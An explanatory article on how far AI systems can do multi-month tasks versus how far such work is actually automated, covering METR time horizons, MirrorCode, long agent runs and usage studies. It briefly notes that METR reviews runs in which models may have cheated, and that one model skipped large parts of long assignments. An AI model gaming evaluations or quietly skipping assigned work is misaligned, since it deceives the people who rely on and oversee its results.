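# When AI systems can do months of work, and when they are put to work: ability versus actual automation

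## What is the difference between an AI system being able to do work and the work being automated?

An AI system is able to do a task if it can finish the task without human help once competent people have set it up. The task is automated only when AI systems routinely do it and people have stopped. Years can pass between the two, and forecasters disagree about how fast AI will change research and the economy partly because some are predicting ability and others automation. The distinction matters most for long tasks. A *multi-month task* is one that would take a skilled person months of working time, regardless of how long the AI system takes.

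Suppose a telephone company employs twelve programmers to maintain a billing program that has grown for fifteen years. In a test, an AI system receives the manual, some sample bills, and a copy of the program that it can run but whose code it can't read. It writes a new program that prints the same bills to the penny. After the test, the twelve programmers still maintain the company's billing program, so their work has not been automated.

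The imaginary company's test resembles a real one, *MirrorCode*, a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) that the research institute Epoch AI developed with METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do on their own. A model has to rebuild a whole program without seeing the original code, and its version must reproduce the original's output exactly. Epoch AI hides about a third of the test cases so that a model cannot pass by storing the expected answers. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines in 14 hours, for $251. Epoch AI believes that an engineer without AI would need between 2 and 17 weeks. The best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests. The toolkit is open-source, so the model's training data may have included its code. Memorisation may have helped, but it is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because models also succeeded on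 programs that showed no sign of it and failed on some that did.

Most of the twelve programmers' work lies outside such a test. In MirrorCode, the original program, its documentation and the example tests define the right answer, but nobody at the company has written that down. The old program makes errors that clerks correct by hand every month. A new tax rule takes effect in January, and the finance department and the lawyers interpret it differently. Someone has to move two million live accounts across, and someone has to take responsibility if the bills are wrong. Todd (2025), a writer on AI forecasting, pointed to such work to explain why knowledge work had not been widely automated, at a time when the longest tasks AI could do took people about an hour. Real jobs, he argued, involve finding out what needs doing, coordinating with colleagues and keeping a project going for days or weeks.

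### Five dates

People often run several events together when they claim that AI "can do" a job. It helps to give each its own date.

| Date | What has happened by then | Who waits if it comes late |
|---|---|---|
| Possible | An existing model could do the task with good scaffolding | Everyone |
| Shown | Someone demonstrates that it can | Those who judge by public evidence, such as forecasters, regulators and likely customers |
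| In-house | The developer uses the system for such work itself | The developer's own research and engineering |
| On sale | Outsiders can buy the system | Customers, and through them the wider economy |
| Routine | AI systems do most work of this kind | Anyone who stands to gain from cheaper or faster work |

*Scaffolding* is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory, instructions and sometimes other agents to work with. It can be simple. For MirrorCode, Epoch AI gave each model a command line, a text editor, a way to run the visible tests, and a way to condense the record of its work when it grew too long. More elaborate scaffolding can get better work from the same model. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), an essay from an AI safety research group ("SWE" is software engineering), describes a model that kept skipping large parts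 of long assignments until the essay's author patched the problem with better prompts and scaffolding.

For this reason nobody observes the possible date directly. A demonstration proves that the ability existed by then, but the ability may be much older. The Redwood essay tentatively estimated that by 1 March 2026 publicly available models, well set up, could complete about half of a favourable class of software tasks that take a person between a month and several years. The class is favourable because the results are easy to check and the work needs few new ideas. Some of the supporting evidence was not yet public, because *MirrorCode* (Rein, 2026) announced the benchmark's first results on 10 April. Customers could therefore buy some of this ability before the evidence for it was published, so the dates need not follow the order of the table.

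*Internal deployment* is a developer's use of its own system inside the company, before or without release. *External release* makes the system available to customers or the public. A developer can also release a system but withhold some of its abilities. *AI Timelines*, published by Habryka, is a written dialogue from 2023 between three forecasters. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, sketched a thought experiment in which a developer releases a model that refuses to help outsiders with AI research, while the same model does most of that research in-house.

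The *deployment lag* is the time from the possible date to the routine date. Suppose, hypothetically, that a model could have rebuilt billing systems in January 2026, a benchmark showed this in June, and outsiders could buy the model in September. If AI systems did most such work by September 2031, the deployment lag is five years and eight months. A journalist who counts from the benchmark gets five years and three months, and a customer who counts from the day of sale gets five years.

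A delay at one stage does not delay every other stage. If the developer postpones the sale by a year, the telephone company is delayed by up to a year, or less if it uses the time to put its records in order, while the developer's own engineers are unaffected because they already have the system. If the telephone company's auditors then take two years to approve the new program, routine use there starts later, but the developer's research continues as before, except for whatever the lost revenue would have paid for. A late demonstration mainly misleads outsiders, and it slows actual use only where people who could have used the system did not know what it could do.

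### What a time horizon measures

Ability on long tasks needs a unit, and the usual one is the *time horizon*: the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. The standard reference is METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. For most tasks METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to do the work, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It then runs the AI system on the same tasks and fits a logistic curve that relates the chance of success to the human time. If a task takes a person *t* hours, the curve can be written as

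p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where *p* is the chance of success, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives one half. The 80% horizon is the value of *t* at which *p* reaches 0.8, and this works out at *h* divided by 4^(1/b). With *b* equal to 1, a system with a 50% horizon of eight hours has an 80% horizon of two. Two numbers fix the entire curve, so the 80% figure is not a fully independent measurement, as METR (2026) acknowledged in a note on the limits of the method.

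A time horizon measures how long a task would take a person, not how long the model runs. The bioinformatics toolkit would take a person 2 to 17 weeks, although the model ran for 14 hours. Another MirrorCode run lasted 19 days without human intervention, but those 19 days are not a time horizon either. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. Many short tasks also do not add up to a long one. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could divide them up. Debugging a complex system can be a long task in the relevant sense, because each repair exposes a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

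A time horizon also depends on which humans are timed. METR's professionals have about five years of experience on average, but they start each task without prior context, like a new hire or a freelancer. A programmer who has maintained the billing system for a decade might finish in twenty minutes what takes a newcomer two hours. The telephone company can therefore learn little from a two-hour horizon about whether an AI system could do what its veterans do in two hours.

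The success rate in a 50% horizon is an average across tasks, and a system can be much more reliable on some tasks than on others of similar length. GPT-5, an OpenAI model of 2025 with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours. It always failed on another third, and its results varied on the rest. A firm whose work resembles the tasks that the system always completes has a dependable tool, but it is hard to know in advance which tasks those are.

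For someone who must rely on the result, the value of a given success rate depends on the cost of checking. Suppose doing the work by hand costs 1, checking a finished piece costs a fraction *c* of that, and the system succeeds with probability *p*. If a failed attempt means doing the work by hand after all, using the system costs *c* + (1 − *p*) on average, leaving aside the cost of running it. That is less than 1 whenever *c* is smaller than *p*, so checking must cost less than half as much as the work at 50% success, and less than four-fifths as much at 80%. Checking a rebuilt billing program costs far less than either limit if the company can run it against millions of old bills, but checking a new pricing scheme may exceed both if a senior accountant has to trace it line by line.

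This calculation assumes that the check catches every failure. If some slip through, and a wrong bill costs far more than the labour that went into it, an 80% success rate is far too low. METR notes that some tasks, where reliability is critical and the result is hard to verify, need success rates of 98% or more before automation is worthwhile. Nobody can yet read horizons at such rates off the published curves, because measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, with almost none of them faulty. Longer horizons also don't reduce human work proportionally, because a system that needs half as many interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways that take longer to fix.

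### Schlep

Checking is one part of what forecasters call *schlep*, the tedious work needed to make a capable system useful, which also includes integration, data access, approvals and changed routines. The word comes from Yiddish, and Paul Graham, a co-founder of the start-up investor Y Combinator, applied it to technology start-ups in *Schlep Blindness* (2012). He wondered why thousands of programmers who had known for over a decade how painful it was to take payments online had built recipe sites instead. Graham thought they unconsciously avoided the work a payments company must do beyond writing software, such as making deals with banks, fighting fraud and complying with regulations. Stripe eventually took on the problem.

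Graham's essay used "schlep" to explain why nobody starts, but AI forecasters adopted the word to explain why things take longer than the technology would suggest. In the 2023 dialogue, Cotra said that AI products had that year reached the level she had naively pictured for 2021. Kokotajlo agreed that useful products had come more slowly than expected, but he did not think the delay would apply equally everywhere. According to Habryka's summary, he held that AI could automate much of the slow part, and that a developer could put a system to work internally sooner because the system would not have to suit general consumers. If he was right, schlep delays routine use much more than in-house use.

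The word "schlep" has a second use that can cause confusion. Redwood Research calls a piece of software "schlep-heavy" when building it involves many separate chores. These chores within the task make it easier for an AI system, which can work through them one at a time. Chores around the task, such as getting the auditors to sign, have the opposite effect.

### "Could replace" and "has replaced"

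*Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from having modest effects on research or the economy to having very large ones. People disagree about its speed, partly because they disagree about which markers to use for its start and end. Astral Codex Ten, a blog, reported that in a model built by Tom Davidson, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, about three years pass between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them. Both markers are possible dates, which depend on what AI can do. An economist who waits for the change to appear in employment figures is using routine dates, which depend on AI being put to work, and might measure a takeoff of a different length in the same world.

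Forecast questions have the same ambiguity, and a small change of wording is enough to bring it out:

- By what year could AI systems replace 99% of today's fully remote jobs?
- By what year will AI systems have replaced 99% of those jobs?

Suppose two forecasters both answer 2032 to the "could" question, but one expects employers to take two years to switch and the other expects twelve. They will answer 2034 and 2044 to the "have replaced" question, a ten-year gap even though they agree about the technology. Similarly, two people who both say 2044 for actual replacement may differ by a decade on when the systems will be good enough.

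The three forecasters of 2023 answered a "could" question, with medians from 4 to 40 years, and one of them specified that drop-in replacements would count even if they had not been rolled out everywhere. They discussed the delay between ability and use only in passing. Erdil expected a delay of a few years, perhaps as long as a decade, even for perfect digital copies of a productive worker, whose ability would not be in doubt, because people would not start using them at once. In later comments under the dialogue, one participant thought that the unreliability and risk of AI systems would add at most one to two decades before AI became very useful, and another thought they would add one to five years.

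## Can AI systems already do tasks that take people months?

AI systems can probably do tasks that take people months about half the time, if the tasks are from the favourable class of easily checked software tasks described earlier. On METR's broader mix of technical tasks, the longest time horizon published by the summer of 2026 was "at least 16 hours", or about two working days. The two findings differ mostly because the tasks were different.

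### How far METR's measurements reach

METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Leading models at the time, such as OpenAI's o3, had a 50% horizon of around 110 minutes, and the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Growth looked faster from 2024 on. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists horizons of about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

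In January 2026, METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, and re-estimated 14 models. The doubling time was 89 days for models released since 2024 and 131 days for models released since 2023. The pace therefore depends heavily on the starting year, and METR found that it is also sensitive to the mix of tasks.

On 8 May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, with an estimate of "at least 16 hours", and warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To estimate the task length at which a system succeeds half the time, METR needs some tasks that the system usually completes and some that it usually fails. Few of its tasks are still hard enough for the newest models. METR's suite had 19 software engineering tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least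 some of the time and four reliably, according to *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, a Planned Obsolescence blog post by Ajeya Cotra, who by then worked at METR. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

With only 19 tasks, METR could hardly tell a system with a 32-hour horizon from one with a 64-hour horizon. Suppose each task would take a person 16 hours, and the logistic curve from the previous section applies with *b* equal to 1. The first system would solve between 12 and 13 tasks on average and the second about 15, but luck alone moves the count by about two in either direction.

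The lengths of the tasks are uncertain too. METR had measured human completion times for only five of the 31 longest tasks in the January suite, and the other times were estimates. Lee quotes David Rein of METR stressing that the measurement is "extremely noisy."

METR's chart also lags behind model releases. An evaluation takes at least one to two weeks because METR runs each task six times, for about a thousand runs in all, and people review the runs in which the model may have cheated. METR has limited staff and skips some releases. In August, its chart still had no value for Claude Opus 4.7, the model that rebuilt the bioinformatics toolkit in MirrorCode.

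In November METR published harder tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) evaluated public models on work that matters for speeding up AI research. Some of the new tasks would take people far longer than any in the original suite, and some are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but the models did worse where the work called for judgment. When METR had them design new evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Adding longer tasks would therefore not be enough to close the gap in METR's scale, because a single number can't describe a system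 that does one kind of long task well and another badly.

### Months of work on easy-to-verify software

Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the Redwood Research essay on massive software tasks, tested the favourable case. He built an orchestrator, a program that runs AI agents and passes work between them, and gave it two software projects that he thought would take people 3 to 30 person-years each. A computer could easily check the results of both projects. He first spent one to two hours writing guidance on what to pursue, how to measure progress and what infrastructure to build on. He could reuse much of this guidance for other projects.

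He estimated that the agents did between 3 and 12 months of useful work on the projects, which people would need years to finish. On one project, the agents' program came close to a large closed-source program or beat it in some respects, but it had bugs and lacked some features. On the other, he expected an impressive program that would still be mostly worse than the best open-source program of its type.

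The code was poor, though Greenblatt later developed methods that he thought would have made most of it acceptable, if still not great. The agents often made bad choices about what to work on next, and tended to stop before trying any serious improvements. He had to remind them which measures mattered, tell them to keep going, and occasionally repeat his instruction to clean up the code, so the runs were not quite "without human help" in the strict sense. He expected that 15 minutes of tips from a person each day would help a lot, because many of the mistakes were obvious even to someone who barely knew the project.

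His figures also rest on his own estimates of how long people would have taken, and nobody else can check them because he did not disclose the projects. He had less reason to exaggerate the systems' abilities than a company selling them, and he reported much weaker results on other tasks with the same set-up. When asked to improve a piece of AI research that people had already optimised well, the agents made as much progress as a strong professional would in anywhere from a few days to a little over a week. They were bad at finding good ideas and deciding which to pursue, and they spent much of their time waiting for experiments to finish. On small, relatively straightforward safety research projects, they completed chunks of work that would take a person between a day and a few weeks.

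From these runs and other demonstrations, Greenblatt estimated that the 50% horizon on easy-to-verify software tasks needing few new ideas was around 20 times METR's. Until recently he had expected a factor of about four, and he now thought that well over 100 was plausible. METR's horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, so a factor of 20 gives 240 hours, or about six working weeks. A factor of four would give 48 hours, and a factor of 100 would give 1,200 hours, or about seven months of work. Whether AI systems can do months of work therefore depends on a multiplier that is still very uncertain.

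Greenblatt thought the 90% horizon was much lower than the 50% horizon, and expected it to be hours or days rather than months even at the end of 2026. The logistic curve gives a similar result. Its 90% horizon is the 50% horizon divided by 9^(1/b), so with *b* equal to 1, a system with a 50% horizon of 240 hours has a 90% horizon of about 27 hours. As with GPT-5, most failures happen because particular tasks are too hard for the system, so a second run at the same task will often fail too.

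### How tests let a system recover from errors

The long runs use a simple method, which the telephone company's billing program can illustrate. Suppose the company has kept 10,000 old bills and the account records used to produce them.

1. The system turns the bills into tests. For each one, it feeds the account record to the new program and compares the output with the old bill.
2. It writes a rough version of the program and runs all the tests. Perhaps 4,000 bills match.
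3. It picks a group of failures, say customers who changed tariff in the middle of a month, and compares the wrong bills with the right ones to find the cause.
4. It repairs the code and runs every test again, including those that had passed. If the repair has broken something else, the number of matching bills drops, and the system undoes the change or tries another.
5. It writes down what it has learned and moves on to the next group of failures. A fresh copy of the model can take over at this point, because the code, the test results and the notes hold most of what it needs.
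6. Now and then it adds tests for cases that the old bills do not cover. A different model can write these, so that one model's misunderstanding does not shape both the program and the tests.

Without the loop of testing and retrying, errors accumulate. Suppose the program has 200 parts and the system gets each part right nine times in ten. The chance that all 200 are right at the first attempt is 0.9^200, less than one in a billion. If a test catches every wrong part and the system can try each part up to five times, each part has a one in 100,000 chance of staying wrong, and the whole program comes out right 99.8% of the time. The system is equally skilled in both cases, but in the second, the tests identify which parts it needs to redo.

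The result then depends on the tests. If they miss one wrong part in twenty and the system retries each part until it passes, about one part in 180 ends up wrong and undetected. The finished program contains one hidden fault on average, and has only a one-in-three chance of containing none. This simple model leaves out repairs that break other parts, and parts that the system gets wrong however often it tries. It does explain why the long runs often produce a program that passes nearly every test but still has bugs.

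Tests that are easy to run also help during training. Developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, and they can run it on a huge scale when a computer does the marking. Greenblatt compared three kinds of task: those the AI system can check for itself, those only its developers can readily check during training, and those nobody can check easily. He judged the drop in performance from the first kind to the second to be much larger than the drop from the second to the third. If he is right, easy checking helps mostly while the system is working on a task, rather than during training.

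The loop works less well for programs that run many processes at once or depend on a clever algorithm, because they are hard to improve one failure at a time. It works much better for schlep-heavy programs, which involve many separate chores. Where the loop works, a system that can keep finding and fixing its mistakes has no obvious limit, so each doubling of the horizon might be easier than the last. Greenblatt thought this had already begun for easy-to-verify software.

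### A compiler and a port

Two public projects used the same method, and more of the human contribution is visible in them. In early 2026 Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 copies of Claude write a C compiler, a program that translates source code in the language C into processor instructions. They produced about 100,000 lines of code over nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of about $20,000, and the resulting compiler could compile the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system. Cotra counts such projects among those that would take people many weeks or months.

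The agents wrote almost all of the compiler, while Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests, the feedback the agents received and the way they shared the work. At one stage every agent was stuck on the same bug, because compiling the kernel is a single large test. Carlini split up the problem by writing a test program that compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC, an established compiler, and the rest with Claude's compiler. If the resulting kernel failed, the fault lay in the files Claude's compiler had handled, so different agents could work on different files.

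The compiler had serious limits. It relied on GCC for a small part of the job it could not do, and the programs it compiled ran more slowly than GCC's did even with all of GCC's optimisations switched off. It can handle the Linux kernel, so a critic in the discussion of Greenblatt's essay who complained that the agents had done only the easy parts understated what they had achieved. But the speed of the compiled programs is a large part of what makes a compiler useful, so this one is not a replacement for GCC.

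Jarred Sumner's port of Bun, the tool he created to run JavaScript programs outside a web browser, is closer to ordinary engineering. The port came to 535,496 lines in 11 days, with one engineer supervising. Someone working eight hours a day would have had to read about 100 lines a minute to get through it all, so the supervisor can't have examined most of the code closely and must have relied on automatic checks. The most valuable input was a working program that people had written years before the port began, and the new program had to match its behaviour. Someone building a new tool has no such program to compare it with.

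### One long task or many short ones?

A commenter on Greenblatt's essay questioned whether these tasks are long at all. He proposed measuring a task by the smallest *T* for which an unlimited supply of people could finish it if each worked on it for only *T* hours and then left. In a rebuild with tests and a working original, a newcomer can pick one failing test, look up how the original behaves, write the missing piece and check that everything else still works, so people who each stayed only a few days might finish it. By this measure, the horizon on such tasks may be a few days or a week, whereas Greenblatt had put it between a month and several years.

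The commenter added that such a crowd would make many mistakes wherever the tests did not cover its code, and that the code would be hard to maintain. People find the same faults in AI-written rebuilds. If he is right, we can learn little from the long runs about tasks that people cannot split up and hand out.

Greenblatt largely accepted the point. He agreed that the horizon could well be only a few days on this measure, but said this would be more significant than it sounds, because a system that could match a succession of people who each stay for a week could speed up AI research a good deal, if the research can be done that way. He also wanted to limit the total labour to perhaps 100 times what the task normally needs, because the comparison stops being meaningful with unlimited labour. AI systems may also become better than people at working this way, because they can get up to speed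 on a project very quickly if earlier workers left notes.

In mid-January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. A few weeks later Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, and she raised her guess for December to more than 100 hours on tasks like METR's. She also began to doubt that the time horizon means much at such lengths. Nobody can usefully divide an hour of debugging among several people, and splitting a day's work on a small browser game is easier but still awkward. But a month-long project often goes faster when different people take different pieces, and a project of several person-years nearly always has to be split.

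If large projects consist entirely of pieces that take a week or two, a system that reliably did 80-hour tasks could make steady progress on a project of any size. Some copies of the system would plan and assign the work, and others would do it. Cotra doubted that this would fully work, because teams benefit from members' unwritten understanding of the whole project. Dividing a six-month project so that people without this understanding could do it might take two months. She still expected the approach to work for a surprisingly large class of software, because AI agents are cheap and patient enough to keep far more detailed records than any human team would.

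One of her colleagues suggested measuring a task by the calendar time a large team would need instead of the time one person would need alone. The two have been nearly the same for METR's tasks of up to about 20 hours, but they could diverge quickly for longer ones. For example, a 1,000-hour project that ten people could finish in three weeks has a team time of about 120 working hours. A system's horizon could then rise sharply in solo hours while growing at the old pace in team hours.

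AI systems may therefore be able to rebuild the telephone company's billing program but not to redesign it. The rebuild splits into thousands of bills that either match or don't. In a redesign, the choice of how to store customer records affects everything that follows, and nobody learns whether it was right until much later.

### How long until METR's horizon reaches a month?

One can extend the measured trend for the broader tasks in METR's suite. If a horizon of *h* hours doubles every *D* months, it reaches *L* hours after *D* × log₂(*L*/*h*) months. At 2,000 working hours a year, one month of work is about 167 hours and three months is 500. A 16-hour horizon would have to double 3.4 times to reach one month of work and 5.0 times to reach three.

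| Starting horizon | Doubling time | One month of work | Three months of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours at 50% success | 89 days | 10 months (March 2027) | 14.5 months (July 2027) |
| 16 hours at 50% success | 4 months | 13.5 months (June 2027) | 20 months (January 2028) |
| 16 hours at 50% success | 207 days | 23 months (April 2028) | 34 months (March 2029) |
| 3.1 hours at 80% success | 4 months | 23 months (April 2028) | 29 months (October 2028) |

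The dates are counted from May 2026, when METR published its horizon estimate for Claude Mythos Preview. METR found a doubling time of 89 days for models since 2024, four months is a common reading of the recent trend, and 207 days is close to the seven months in the original paper. Doubling every 89 days gives a horizon of about 100 hours at the end of December 2026, which is also Cotra's guess, and doubling every four months gives about 62 hours.

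The starting point is uncertain, because 16 hours is a lower bound. If the true value was 32 hours, the time in every 50% row shortens by one doubling time, which is three months at the fastest rate and nearly seven at the slowest. The model's 80% horizon is also uncertain. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, put it at about four hours, which would bring the date for one-month tasks forward by six weeks.

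The table also assumes a constant doubling time. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, gave a reason to expect a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. Companies had made quick gains by spending more on reinforcement learning, and could not keep multiplying that spending once it made up a large share of their computing costs. The post projected horizons of around six months in early 2028 if the fast pace instead held through 2027. AI systems that help with AI research could shorten the doubling time. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, in The Indian Express, reported that a METR investigation had found the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models growing about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon reaches a month of work after 12 months and three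 months of work after about 16, compared with 13.5 and 20 months in the table.

Extending the line further assumes that each doubling of the human time adds the same difficulty, however long the task. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this by fitting a more flexible curve to the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the systems. Elsewhere difficulty rose almost steadily with each doubling, so going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best models moved through the easier range in 2023 and 2024, between GPT-4 and o1, so any trend fitted to those years probably overstates how fast they would have progressed had difficulty risen steadily. The almost steady rise above 30 minutes gives some support for extending the line, but only within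 the range of task lengths tested, and hardly any of the tasks are as long as a month.

The dates in the last row also depend on the 80% horizon doubling as fast as the 50% horizon. METR finds the two trends very similar. A commenter on the forum post thought that the 80% horizon had returned to its older, slower growth rate after o3, which would make those dates later.

Finally, the table holds only for tasks like METR's, and real jobs include many other kinds of work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six recent models met Epoch AI's standard for an employee when doing Epoch's own work. Naam used OpenAI data on its researchers' real tasks to estimate an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. Reaching a month of work from there would take 9.3 doublings, or just over three years at four months per doubling. Naam also found that this horizon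 was growing much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

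## How much independent work are AI systems given in practice?

Most people give AI systems small pieces of work and step in often. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, the model typically works for about 45 seconds before it stops. Some runs are much longer, and people were handing over bigger tasks in mid-2026 than in late 2025. But none of the large usage studies of 2026 counts tasks that would take a person months.

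### What Anthropic could see

The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). The paper defines an *agent* as an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running code or sending messages. Anthropic combined two sources of data because each leaves out something important.

One source is Claude Code. Anthropic runs this product itself, so it can follow a whole session, time how long the model works and record when the user interrupts. Nearly all of this work is software engineering. The other source is the public API, which other companies use to build Claude into their own products. It covers thousands of customers and many kinds of work, but Anthropic cannot reliably tell which requests belong to the same job. Anthropic therefore looked at single *tool calls*, such as one edit to a file or one message sent, and had Claude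 rate each from its context. The sample contained 998,481 tool calls, nearly half of them from software engineering.

Suppose a telephone company's programmers use Claude Code to repair an old billing program. Anthropic can see that a repair took six exchanges and that the programmer stopped the model twice. If the company also builds its own agent on the API to answer customers' questions about their bills, Anthropic can see that the agent looked up an account and wrote a reply, but not whether a clerk read the reply before it went out.

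### How long Claude works before it stops

Anthropic measured how long Claude Code works in each turn, which begins when Claude starts working and ends when it finishes or asks a question, or when the user interrupts. The median turn lasted around 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. A typical session has about four turns, so roughly one session in 250 includes a turn that long.

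The longest turns became somewhat shorter from mid-January, and Anthropic put the figure at about 42 minutes when it published the study. The number of Claude Code users had doubled between January and mid-February, and people returning from the holidays may have moved from hobby projects to narrower tasks at work. The longest turns can therefore get shorter when the users or their tasks change, even if the model is as capable as before. Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, read the chart as showing a rebound once Claude Opus 4.6 came out.

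### Approvals and interruptions

By default, Claude Code asks the user's permission before each action, but users can switch to full auto-approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions used auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 used it in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used the tool around ten times. Anthropic attributes this to beginners checking each step in advance, while experienced users let Claude run and step in when something goes wrong. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction.

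Experience may not explain all of the difference. The approval data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the study appeared five months later had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing from the start than others to let Claude run.

Claude often stops on its own. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. When it stopped itself, it was offering a choice between approaches in 35% of cases and needed a password or other access in 12%. In the billing repair, Claude might ask whether to round the tax on each line or on the whole bill, and then ask for access to the test database. A very good human programmer who was new to the company would also have to ask for both.

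In the API data, about 80% of tool calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. Only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, such as emailing a customer, though that is still about 8,000 actions in the sample. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of tool calls. This share was 87% on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Approving every step becomes impractical when there are hundreds, so people supervise individual steps least on the tasks that come closest to months of work.

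The 73% figure could be too high or too low. When Anthropic checked Claude's ratings by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it said no person was involved, but it sometimes detected a person who wasn't there. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds. But a customer's staff may also review the work later, where Anthropic can't observe them, and the figure would miss that involvement. The percentages also count actions rather than jobs, so a programming job with 500 edits counts 500 times and a refund that takes two actions counts twice. They therefore don't measure the share of agents that work under supervision.

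### Is there a deployment overhang?

Anthropic concluded that there is a significant *deployment overhang*, meaning that existing systems have abilities their users do not yet draw on. If ability alone set the length of the longest turns, it should have jumped whenever a new model came out. It rose smoothly instead, which suggests that users were gradually learning to hand over work that the models could already do. Anthropic also cited data from its own staff. Between August and December 2025, Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

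The smooth rise is the better evidence, but growing ability could also produce a fairly smooth line, because users don't all switch to a new model on the same day and Anthropic improves Claude Code daily. The staff figures are weaker evidence, because better models would succeed more often and need less help even if users had been using everything the earlier models could do.

Short turns don't prove that ability is going unused. Someone who wants a button moved on a web page may need only a 45-second turn. Ability goes unused only if people have longer tasks that Claude could do and don't hand them over, and the length of turns doesn't show how many such tasks there are.

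Anthropic compared its 42-minute figure with METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% time horizon of nearly five hours. It warned that the two figures are not directly comparable, because METR's is human working time and the 42 minutes are running time. The gap between them therefore does not show how much of the model's ability goes unused.

When Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt the bioinformatics toolkit in MirrorCode, it worked 6 to 49 times as fast as an engineer would, assuming a 40-hour week. At those speeds, it would do 4 to 36 hours of human work in a 45-minute turn, anywhere from slightly less than METR's five hours to several times more. The ratio would differ for other kinds of work, and nobody has measured it for the turns in Anthropic's data.

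The figures would not be comparable even after converting the units. METR's figure is for a system that succeeds 50% of the time and has nobody to ask for help. Anthropic's figure comes from the longest of all turns, whether or not the work succeeded, and a turn ends as soon as Claude asks a question. A programmer could take Claude through a five-hour task in thirty two-minute turns, none of which would count among the longest. If the next model worked twice as fast, turns would get shorter even if people delegated just as much work.

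Anthropic has an interest in the finding because it earns more when customers give Claude more work. It also used the study to argue that rules should not require people to approve every action. The usage data come only from Anthropic and are private, so outsiders can't repeat the analysis. Some of the riskiest actions in the sample were probably security tests rather than real work. Anthropic also published details that weaken its case, including the drop after mid-January and the errors in Claude's ratings. The evidence makes an overhang plausible but doesn't establish how large it is.

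Another way to look for unused ability is to compare people who have access to similar systems. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) covers the use of Codex, OpenAI's agent for programming and other office work. Among people with personal accounts who used either ChatGPT or Codex over a four-week period, fewer than 1% used Codex. The share was 17.3% among users with business accounts, and almost everyone at OpenAI used it. Differences this large are hard to explain by the models' abilities alone, but they partly reflect different needs, because a person planning a holiday has less use for a programming agent than an OpenAI engineer does. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in Codex, and the study's two university authors worked on it as paid contractors.

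### Longer tasks since February

Johnston and colleagues also measured tasks by how long they would take a person, which makes their figures easier to compare with time horizons. They took a 0.1% random sample of personal accounts whose owners had allowed OpenAI to train on their data. A small OpenAI model read the requests and estimated how long an experienced person would need for each. The share of users who made at least one request that would take a person an hour or more rose from 35.4% in December 2025 to 70.2% in May 2026. For requests of eight hours or more, the share rose from 2.1% to 25.6%.

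These figures are compatible with turns of 45 seconds, because a single large request in a month puts a user in the eight-hour group, even if the other two hundred requests were tiny. They also count what people asked for, and Codex may have failed at much of it. OpenAI's summary of the study, *How agents are transforming work* (2026), describes the estimates as directional rather than exact. Johnston and colleagues tested the estimating model on 1,000 problems from a competitive programming site. These are self-contained puzzles, so the test gives little assurance about the model's estimates for work that takes a day or longer.

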